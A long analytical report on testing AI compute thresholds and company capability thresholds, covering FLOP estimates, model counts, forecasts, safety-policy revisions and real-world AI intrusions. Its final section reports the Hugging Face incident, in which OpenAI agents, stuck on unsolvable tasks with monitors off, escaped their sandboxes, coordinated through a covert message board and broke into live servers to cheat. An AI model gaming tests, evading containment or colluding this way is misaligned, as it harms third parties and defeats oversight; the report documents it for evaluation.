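For many closed models, performance is the only available evidence of training compute. In these cases, Epoch AI takes models whose training compute is known and fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score on each of several standard tests. It then uses each curve to convert the closed model's score into a compute estimate, and takes the median of those estimates.

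To check the method, Epoch AI applied it to models with known compute, leaving each one out of the fit in turn. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. Some of the errors would have changed a model's classification:

| Model | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from test scores (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
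| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |

Estimating training computation from a model's scores would have wrongly placed Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, above the European line. The method also tends to overestimate the computation used to train newer models, because it relies on a curve fitted to older ones and better algorithms now let developers reach the same score with less computation. Epoch AI declined to use the method on Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. It also excluded "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores partly reflect computation spent after training.

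Testing a threshold involves checking whether models trained with more compute are more capable. If a tester has inferred the models' compute from their capability, the result will almost automatically be yes, because capable models will have received high estimates. Models with such estimates can go on a list of probable crossings, but they should not count as evidence that compute predicts capability.

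### What the laws add to the total

The laws count compute beyond pre-training. For a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens of pre-training data, the formula gives 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European line.

**Reinforcement learning.** The model now practises on problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Suppose it writes 1.5 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on all of them. Writing a token takes two operations per parameter, so writing the attempts takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and training on them takes another 9 × 10^23. The model's total is 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP if both are counted, which is over the line, but 9.9 × 10^24 if only the training is counted, which is under it.

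In the EU, the attempts presumably count as private artificial data. SB 53 includes reinforcement learning but doesn't specify whether that covers generating the attempts. The same doubt would arise for a model ten times larger, near California's 10^26 line. Both totals for the invented model are within the EU's 30% tolerance, so a careful tester would label it "uncertain" whichever total they used.

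**Synthetic data.** Suppose instead that a larger model, with 400 billion active parameters, generated 2 trillion tokens of text, and the developer used half of them for pre-training. Generating all 2 trillion took 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings the EU total to 1.06 × 10^25. If the developer had taken the same text from a public dataset, the total would have stayed at 9.0 × 10^24. SB 53 lists the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but not data generation, so on a literal reading its total is 9.0 × 10^24 in both cases.

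For fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B, the EU's limit is a third of the original training compute, or about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is itself above the European line. Very few companies will fine-tune on that scale, so the many variants of Llama 3.1 add almost no legal crossings. SB 53 applies to a company only if the company itself has used, or intends to use, enough computation to pass 10^26 FLOP. A start-up that lightly fine-tunes a giant open model is therefore not covered, although its model may be as capable as the original.

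**Distillation.** The distilled "student" in the earlier example has 20 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, so its training takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, not counting its parent's training. The parent's outputs are synthetic data, so in the EU the compute used to generate them privately should count. If a parent with 500 billion active parameters writes a tenth of the student's training text, that adds 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP and nearly doubles the total. If it writes all of the text, that adds 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and the student crosses the EU line. SB 53 has no specific rule for distillation.

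These differences matter most for models within about a factor of two of a threshold. For a model far above or below it, every counting method gives the same classification.

### The models on record

Epoch AI has the fullest public list of models above 10^25 FLOP. Its count up to 2024 also appears in Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The totals are cumulative:

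| Date | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 0 | 0 |
| End of 2023 | 4 | 0 |
| End of 2024 | 24 | 0 |
| April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| Mid-2025 | 33 | 2 |

GPT-4 was the first model above 10^25, in March 2023. The first above 10^26 was Grok-3, which Epoch AI estimates at 4.6 × 10^26. Elon Musk's company xAI released it in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the executive order, so no known model above the order's general threshold was released while the order was in force. However, Epoch AI assumes that Grok-3's training run lasted about 100 days, so most of that training must have happened before the revocation. The regulator's test should use the date training began, because the order required companies to report planned training, while a test of what models did in the world should use the release date.

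The count of models estimated above 10^26 is unstable. There were two in April, but the second on the mid-2025 list is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May. The estimate for April's second model had therefore been lowered or removed by then.

Of the 33 estimates, Epoch AI labels nine as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Eight other models have no estimate, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and three video generators. Epoch AI inferred from the quality of these eight models and their developers' resources that they had crossed the line. It also lists 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 but cannot confidently rule out.

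The table uses ten well-known models to illustrate what a usable record might look like. The last two columns allow for an error of 30% in figures from the model's design or the developer, a factor of 2 in estimates from hardware, and a factor of 2.2 in estimates from test scores. They use Epoch AI's own range where it gives one.

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Basis | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
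| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Design | No | No |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | Design | Uncertain | No |
| Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Developer's figure | Uncertain | No |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | Design | Yes | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Hardware | Yes | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Cost | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Design | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Test scores | Yes | Uncertain |
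| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with related models | Yes | Uncertain |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Hardware | Yes | Yes |

Most of the 33 models fall between the European and American thresholds, which is enough models to compare the two. Only one model in the mid-2025 data is reasonably certain to have crossed the American threshold of 10^26, and one model is too few to calculate a meaningful false alarm ratio.

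The list is also biased in a way that makes the thresholds look more accurate than they were. Epoch AI reviewed releases from seven companies with enough hardware for very large training runs, including Google, OpenAI and Meta. For lesser-known developers, it mainly searched benchmarks and leaderboards for scores at least as good as those of models known to be near or above 10^25 FLOP. That search could easily miss a mediocre model that a little-known company had trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would count as a false alarm for the threshold.

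Coverage is thinner at lower compute levels. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 met the criteria for its "notable" list, such as high citation counts or wide use. Kumar and Manning's historical counts, which come from the notable list, show 25 new models above 10^23 FLOP in 2023, while Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* counts more than 40 for that year. A tester who uses only notable models will therefore undercount correct passes and may miss a dangerous small model that few people cited. Neither list includes models that developers never revealed.

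### Biological models above 10^23

The executive order's threshold for biology was a thousand times lower, and at least one model had passed it before Biden signed the order. xTrimoPGLM, a protein model that Chinese researchers described in mid-2023, has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. Its training compute was about 6 × 10^23 FLOP by the formula. In 2024, EvolutionaryScale reported about 10^24 FLOP for its protein model ESM3. Evo 2, a DNA model from 2025 with 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion training tokens, used about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the same formula.

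These three models are only examples. Epoch AI's separate dataset of biology models lists their training compute and is the natural place to look for others. None of the three is close to the general thresholds, and Epoch AI's search for biology models above 10^25 found none. A tester who scored them only against the general thresholds would record them all as below the thresholds and would count any dangerous one as a miss.

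### Forecasts of the count

Two forecasts from spring 2025 can be compared with these numbers. Kumar and Manning started with the total compute available for AI, which they assumed would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They assumed the largest training run in any year would use between 5% and 50% of that year's training compute, and divided the rest among smaller models in the same pattern as in 2017–2023.

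In its May 2025 forecast, Epoch AI started with the largest training run instead. It projected how much a developer would spend on hardware, how fast chips would improve and how long training would last. It used these projections to estimate the size of the biggest model each year, then drew the sizes of other models from the historical spread.

| Date | Threshold | Kumar and Manning, median (90% interval) | Epoch AI, median | Recorded |
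|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 10^25 | 23 (18–27) | – | 24 |
| End of 2025 | 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | – | 33 by mid-2025 |
| End of 2025 | 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | About 10 | 2 by mid-2025 |
| End of 2026 | 10^25 | 77 (51–119) | – | – |
| End of 2026 | 10^26 | 24 (12–38) | About 30 | – |
| End of 2027 | 10^26 | 47 (27–81) | About 80 | – |

The close match for 2024 is less impressive because Kumar and Manning had already set that year's largest model to the estimated size of GPT-4o. They also checked their method against 2020–2023, and all the recorded counts fell within their 90% intervals, but they had fitted the method to data that included those years.

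The first half of 2025 is a better test, though a short one. The number of models above 10^25 rose by nine, and another nine in the second half would have brought it to 42, close to the median of 45. Developers added two models above 10^26 in those six months, one of them doubtful. At that rate there would have been about four by the end of the year, which is inside Kumar and Manning's interval but less than half of Epoch AI's figure.

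An older projection was also slightly early. *Tracking large-scale AI models* projected that the top models would pass 10^26 in 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year. Grok-3 passed it in early 2025.

Epoch AI's pessimistic scenario for 2026 has about 10 models above 10^26, and its optimistic scenario has about 80. Epoch AI found little evidence about how better algorithms would affect the amount of compute developers choose to use, so it left that effect out, which now looks like an important omission.

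Neither forecast predicts how many models a regulator will have to deal with. Kumar and Manning point out that some models are available only outside the EU or the United States, and that European duties did not apply before August 2025. Both facts lower the legal count, but modified models could raise it. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from V3, as one model because they share a pre-training run, while a law that counted each release would treat them as two.

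### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP. These included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capability and some that were well below that figure. The fullest account is *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家). A newswire item from 财联社, *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026), reports the same central statement.

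McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, and attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. McCandlish also said that the rules didn't cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because they relied only on the 10^26 compute threshold. If that was the reason, the model involved must have been below the threshold.

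This evidence comes from inside a leading company, so it is much better than a guess from test scores. Anthropic also had some reason to keep quiet. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information hurt its competitive position, and said that the lower threshold of 10^25 Anthropic now favours would probably affect it more than most developers. But the company also had a policy position to support, and saying that its models are unusually efficient is good publicity.

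The statement gives no total for any model and doesn't name the models below the line. "Most" could mean six models out of ten, or nine. There is also no full account of what Anthropic counted. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that McCandlish later confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run. It is still unclear whether Anthropic counted synthetic data, the attempts generated during reinforcement learning, or an earlier model from which a newer one was built. Any of these could move a model across the line if it was already close.

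Replying to that post, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the computation behind frontier models, guessed that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below 10^26 and that the more powerful Mythos and Fable models were probably above it. Nesov had estimated about 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 series but lowered that figure after the announcement. These guesses are consistent with what McCandlish said, but they come from an outsider, so a tester should mark all these models "uncertain" for now.

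The disclosure also casts doubt on Epoch AI's older estimate for Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI arrived at 1.5 × 10^26 by comparing Opus 4 with related models, and thought the true value was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. McCandlish was talking about models from 2026, not Opus 4, but if most of Anthropic's later models were below 10^26, the lower half of that range now seems more likely. Without Opus 4, Grok-3 would be the only model on the mid-2025 list with an estimate above 10^26.

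A shortage of money doesn't explain the small training runs. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $70 million, which is less than 1% of that quarter's spending. Real costs may differ, but not by enough to change this conclusion. Most of the money must have gone to other uses, such as serving customers and running experiments. The forecasts used growing budgets to predict the size of training runs, and this method worked poorly for Anthropic in 2026.

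On the same day, Kaplan (2026) published the pre-training loss of Anthropic's models over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. These figures can't confirm McCandlish's statement because they measure the result of pre-training rather than the compute used, and they leave out reinforcement learning.

Four days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, had put leading frontier models at roughly 10^27 FLOP while arguing against a proposed federal threshold of 10^25, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His figure is at least ten times the one for most of the year's Claude models.

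The two statements could both be true. Sacks may have meant the very largest models from any company, while McCandlish was describing most of the models from one. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was two models above 10^27 by the end of 2026, with a 90% interval of zero to five, so a few runs of that size would not be surprising. But the report of Sacks's remarks includes no model names or method. Entering 10^27 for every leading model would be a mistake because, according to McCandlish, some models that advanced the frontier used less than a tenth of that.

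These statements therefore aren't enough to score the forecasts of 24 and 30 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026, though Anthropic's share of the total is probably smaller than many people assumed. Scoring them requires compute figures for individual models from several companies. Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that the companies already have these figures and could publish them right away. Separate totals for pre-training, later training and data generation would be most useful for testing thresholds, because anyone could then apply either law's counting rules.

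## Finding which models crossed the companies' own capability thresholds

Training compute is usually secret, but AI companies release a system card with each new model, a report on the model's tests that gives the company's own view of what it can do. Crossings of the companies' capability thresholds should therefore be easier to find than crossings of the legal ones. But the companies often avoid saying plainly whether a model crossed a threshold, and they have since rewritten most of the thresholds.

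### The original wording

Anthropic (2023) published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels, and put its Claude 2 model at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever it could not provide the protections a level required.

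OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. According to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*, OpenAI would deploy a model only if its rating with safeguards in place was medium or lower. The threshold to test is therefore a "high" rating before safeguards.

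In May 2024 Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, announced Google DeepMind's version. It had seven "Critical Capability Levels" in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. In paraphrase, the main lines in the three first versions were:

| Policy | Weapons | Computer attacks | Autonomy and AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse | Covered by the same test | Passes half of a set of tasks that take an expert 2–8 hours |
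| OpenAI, High | Lets someone with basic training create a known threat, or an expert develop a new one | Develops high-value attacks on hardened targets without human help | Does open-ended research that is a significant step towards self-improvement |
| Google, first critical levels | Significantly helps a non-expert develop a known biological threat | Automates opportunistic attacks on weakly defended organizations | Rents hardware to run copies of itself, or significantly speeds up AI research |

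Meta published its policy in February 2025, and xAI published a full policy that August. A model crosses Meta's strictest threshold if it would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack, which depends on what else attackers could use. One of xAI's main criteria is that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted information. A very capable model that reliably refuses would meet that criterion, so it measures safeguards and can't serve as a capability threshold.

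Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews most of these documents, was glad OpenAI had a framework at all. But in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, he thought the Critical thresholds and the High threshold for autonomy were too high.

### How a company decides

As under the 2023 executive order, a model can cross these thresholds even if safeguards keep users from reaching the dangerous ability. Under Anthropic's first policy, a model counted as ASL-3 if further training, costing less than 1% of the original training cost, could bring out that ability. Someone who stole the model could almost certainly remove its refusals for that amount.

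Companies also set their tests to trigger early. In Anthropic's autonomy test, the five placeholder tasks included exploiting a basic database flaw and adding a feature to well-known web software. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it triggered the test by passing at least half the tasks, meaning three of the five.

This test is easy to trigger, because a model needs only one success in ten tries to pass a task and only has to pass three of the five tasks. A model with an independent 10% chance of success on each try would pass a given task with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, and would pass at least three of the five with probability of about 77%.

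Anthropic wanted a sixfold buffer, so a model that triggered the test would still need about six times more effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) to become dangerous. The company would repeat the tests after every fourfold increase. In the worst case, a model would just miss the warning at one test and have four times the effective compute by the next, which still left a factor of 1.5 before the danger point. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critical forum post, reports that Google also planned a buffer of at least six but would test only after every sixfold increase, which leaves no margin if the buffer is exactly six.

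Both plans assume that evaluators can express danger as a multiple of compute. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its public log of policy changes that by October 2024 it could not do this with confidence. It had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and had relied on rough predictions instead.

Anthropic then reversed the burden of proof in version 2.0 of the policy, in October 2024. Its staff now had to make the case that a model was far enough from a threshold, and if they couldn't, the company would add the safeguards anyway. OpenAI does much the same and calls it a precautionary approach.

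People make the final decision. Under the arrangement OpenAI set up in 2023, an advisory group makes a recommendation, the chief executive decides, and the board can overrule that decision (*OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*). Judgement has also become more important as models have become too capable for the tests. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had "saturated" most of Anthropic's autonomy evaluations, scoring too close to the maximum for the results to reveal much. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic had based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

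A record of crossings needs more than "yes" and "no". A company may declare a crossing, take precautions because it can't rule one out, report that a model reached a warning level, or judge that the model has not crossed. Taking precautions doesn't establish that the model has the ability, so a tester who counts them as crossings will record some that nobody has confirmed.

### Biological and chemical weapons

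Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May 2025, was the first model to get ASL-3 safeguards. In one trial, participants who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic had ruled out a threshold crossing for every earlier model. It decided that it could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it didn't say that the model had crossed the threshold.

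Its statements became firmer over the next 15 months. In April 2026, according to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model had "likely crossed" the threshold for known weapons. In June, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having the ability. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 stated the judgement plainly: the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. (Anthropic releases each recent model in two forms. Mythos has looser safeguards and is for vetted users, while Fable is the same model with stricter ones.)

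These statements date the crossing anywhere from May 2025 to September 2026. A tester who needs a single date should calculate the score twice, once with the earliest date and once with the latest.

Anthropic has a second threshold, now called CB-2, for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. It judged that Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 all fell short, though "with some uncertainty" for 5.1. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which experts worked on two difficult scenarios with 5.2, which was released in November 2026. In one, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and in the other 14 of 16 said so. Graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility,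 and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but wants the company to say what score would have changed it.

In February 2025, OpenAI warned that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It first used its High rating in this area in July, for ChatGPT agent. This was also a precaution, since OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had this ability. It treated GPT-5 as High in August. That same month, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the warning level for weapons of mass destruction, but it did not declare that the model had reached the critical level.

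### Computer attacks

In February 2026, OpenAI gave its first High rating in cybersecurity to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it had trained directly to find software vulnerabilities. The company again called the rating a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the model could carry out an attack from start to finish.

Google's warnings began earlier, in spring 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the warning level for help with cyberattacks. Gemini 3 Pro also reached it in November. Google did not say that either model had reached the critical level. Google and OpenAI may have seen similar abilities and recorded them differently, because OpenAI's published scale has no separate warning level.

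Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has no cyber threshold in its current policy, so a Claude model that can break into well-defended networks doesn't cross a threshold for that ability alone. The table of thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has four rows: known weapons, novel weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The 2023 policy named cyberattacks alongside weapons of mass destruction as a kind of misuse that could put a model at ASL-3. Anthropic still tests for hacking ability. It reported that Mythos 5.1 and its Fable twin had the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released, and it limited direct access to Mythos partly for that reason. To include Claude models in a test of cyber thresholds, a tester has to apply the 2023 wording or use OpenAI's threshold.

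### Automated AI research

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two the following March. A model would reach the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level. It added that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to the one a crossing would have required, instead of relying on those assessments alone. A tester who recorded only "not crossed" would miss this partial precaution.

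Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the entry-level threshold and kept the one for dramatic acceleration. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its models did not meet this threshold either. According to a news report carried by Webull, Anthropic's research had become significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and the company was less confident than before because its most concrete tests were saturating. METR reviewed the same models and thought it plausible that they had already crossed it.

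By November, people openly disagreed about whether Anthropic had met the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic wrote in an S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought it already had, based on METR's report and the text of the policy (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). A few days later, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected.

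Outsiders cannot settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Models would also meet the threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, but nobody in this dispute argues that they can. METR (2026) thought Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research, though METR was uncertain.

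The main entries so far look like this:

| Date | Model | Threshold | Company's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google, cyber | Warning level |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic, known weapons | Precaution |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Precaution |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Google, weapons | Warning level |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google, cyber | Warning level |
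| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI High, cyber | Precaution |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, entry-level research | Not crossed, with a partial precaution |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic, known weapons | Likely crossed |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic, known weapons | Declared |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic, novel weapons | Not crossed, "with some uncertainty" |
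| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic, novel weapons | Not crossed |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic, automated research | Not crossed, but disputed |

Only one of the twelve entries is an outright declaration.

### What the companies changed, and when

Most of the important changes came when a model was already close to the relevant threshold, or shortly before a company announced that one was.

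| Date | Change | Where the models stood |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic turns its autonomy threshold into a "checkpoint" that triggers only more testing | Claude 3 Opus had failed at least three of the five placeholder tasks in March |
| March 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to define each level's tests before training models at the level below | Opus 4 came out 52 days later |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion | Several models had a medium rating, one step below High |
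| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic no longer requires ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders | Opus 4 came out eight days later |
| February 2026 | Anthropic removes the entry-level research threshold and its unconditional promise to pause | It had just said that ruling out a crossing was increasingly difficult |
| May 2026 | Anthropic rewrites the novel-weapons threshold | It judged Mythos 5 to be below the new line in June |
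| July 2026 | Anthropic rewrites the automated-research threshold | Its August report put acceleration at just under the trigger |

The companies gave a reason for each change. Anthropic said in 2024 that it had adopted the autonomy threshold partly as a placeholder while it learned more, and that it no longer believed abilities at that level needed ASL-3 protection. It excluded insider threats from the security standard because it thought people were more likely to misuse a model without safeguards through a widely shared jailbreak (a trick that defeats safeguards) than by stealing the model.

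OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category and said it would instead handle it through its rules for model behavior, its limits on political uses and its investigations of misuse. This was surprising because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had predicted in 2023 that AI would reach superhuman persuasion "well before" superhuman general intelligence, according to The Decoder. Google, by contrast, added a critical level for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

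The February 2026 rewrite was the largest. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It now promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead. In 2023 it had been stricter, writing that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable.

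In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't follow, but worries that others will use the change as an excuse. Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and sees almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models, since Anthropic itself decides whether its safety argument is good enough.

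The research threshold changed three times in 2026, and the details affect the score. In February it was the point at which a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Readers asked whether that meant doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic said it meant progress. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings 3 times as much compute and 3 times better algorithms, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for 81-fold growth (9 × 9). Researchers could become twice as productive without effective compute growing nearly that much.

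The July version also covers a case in which progress would have slowed to half its usual rate without AI tools, and the tools brought it back to normal. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without it, but Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because it wants to detect progress that is speeding up. That aim is reasonable, but it makes the threshold harder to cross than one that compares progress with and without AI.

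Under the old February wording, a model crossed the novel-weapons threshold if it could "significantly help" a team such as a moderately resourced, expert-backed one. The new wording requires more ability, since the model must be able to stand in for specialists of whom there are perhaps a few hundred in the world. But it lowers the required severity from weapons far worse than Covid-19 to weapons at least comparable to it. Given what the participants in the exercise said, Mythos 5.2 might well count as a significant help to experts under the old wording, though those scenarios were not attempts to build a weapon.

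There are innocent explanations for some of the timing, although it looks bad. People tend to notice that a definition is unclear only when they have to apply it, which happens when a model gets close to the threshold. Companies also strengthened or added thresholds over the same period. Anthropic did this with its two thresholds for AI research and one for novel weapons, and Google added a category for deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims. As their models approached the threshold for helping novices make weapons, Anthropic and OpenAI both applied it rather than removing it.

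Mowshowitz's prediction in *Anthropic Risk Report* fits most of this history. If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. If a model is obviously risky but hasn't technically crossed, the company will act as though it had. Mowshowitz would still prefer companies to honor a threshold even when they think a crossing should not count.

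### One model, two answers

A tester should score each model against the company's first wording of a threshold and record the results under later wordings in a separate column. Otherwise a company could avoid ever being wrong by changing the threshold before each new model. Some first wordings are later than 2023. Anthropic's threshold for AI research dates from October 2024, and its threshold for novel weapons dates from March 2025.

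Claude Opus 4.6 would almost certainly have crossed the autonomy threshold in Anthropic's 2023 policy. Under that policy, passing half of the autonomy tasks was enough by itself to put a model at ASL-3. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, and the original placeholder tasks were routine work for coding models of that generation.

Version 2.2 was in force when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and under it the same level of ability was only a checkpoint that called for further testing. The threshold that could trigger stronger safeguards was the full automation of entry-level research, and Anthropic judged that the model had not reached it. Opus 4.6 therefore counts as having crossed the threshold under the first wording but not under the later one.

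The difference had little practical effect at the time, because Opus 4.6 already had ASL-3 safeguards due to concerns about biology. But it matters for the score, because the two versions of the policy imply opposite predictions. The 2023 version treated a model that could work alone for several hours as dangerous enough to need stronger protection, even if it had no useful knowledge of weapons. In 2024 Anthropic decided that this ability alone did not make a model that dangerous. The later behavior of such models on real computer systems is evidence for one view or the other.

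## Checking what the models did: computer intrusions and unsanctioned actions

Computer attacks are now the best-documented danger. During 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all broke into the systems of real organizations, mostly during tests of their hacking ability. Criminals and state-backed groups have also used AI to carry out attacks. For each event, anyone testing past thresholds needs to know the date, which model was involved, whether the company had released that model, whether it ran with reduced safeguards, whether the company had already declared a relevant capability threshold crossed, and how much harm followed.

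### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were supposed to have no internet access broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI summarized the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which it published on 26 August with a longer technical report.

Two models took part. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents and never meant to release, carried out most of the activity. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use in a more protected form. OpenAI describes the two as comparable in scale. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 transcripts and estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

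OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw to obtain a secret answer. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products. It also wasn't running the automatic monitors it uses in much of its other work to read models' written reasoning. Many copies of the models worked as separate agents, each inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The sandbox's only outside link was a service for installing software.

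OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some of those may have no solution. Agents stuck on those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They found previously unknown flaws in the software service, used it as a message board and reached the internet through it. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold useful answers. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. A few refused, writing in their reasoning that the attack was unethical.

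Between 10 and 13 July, the agents used login details that people had accidentally exposed online and new flaws in Hugging Face's software. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

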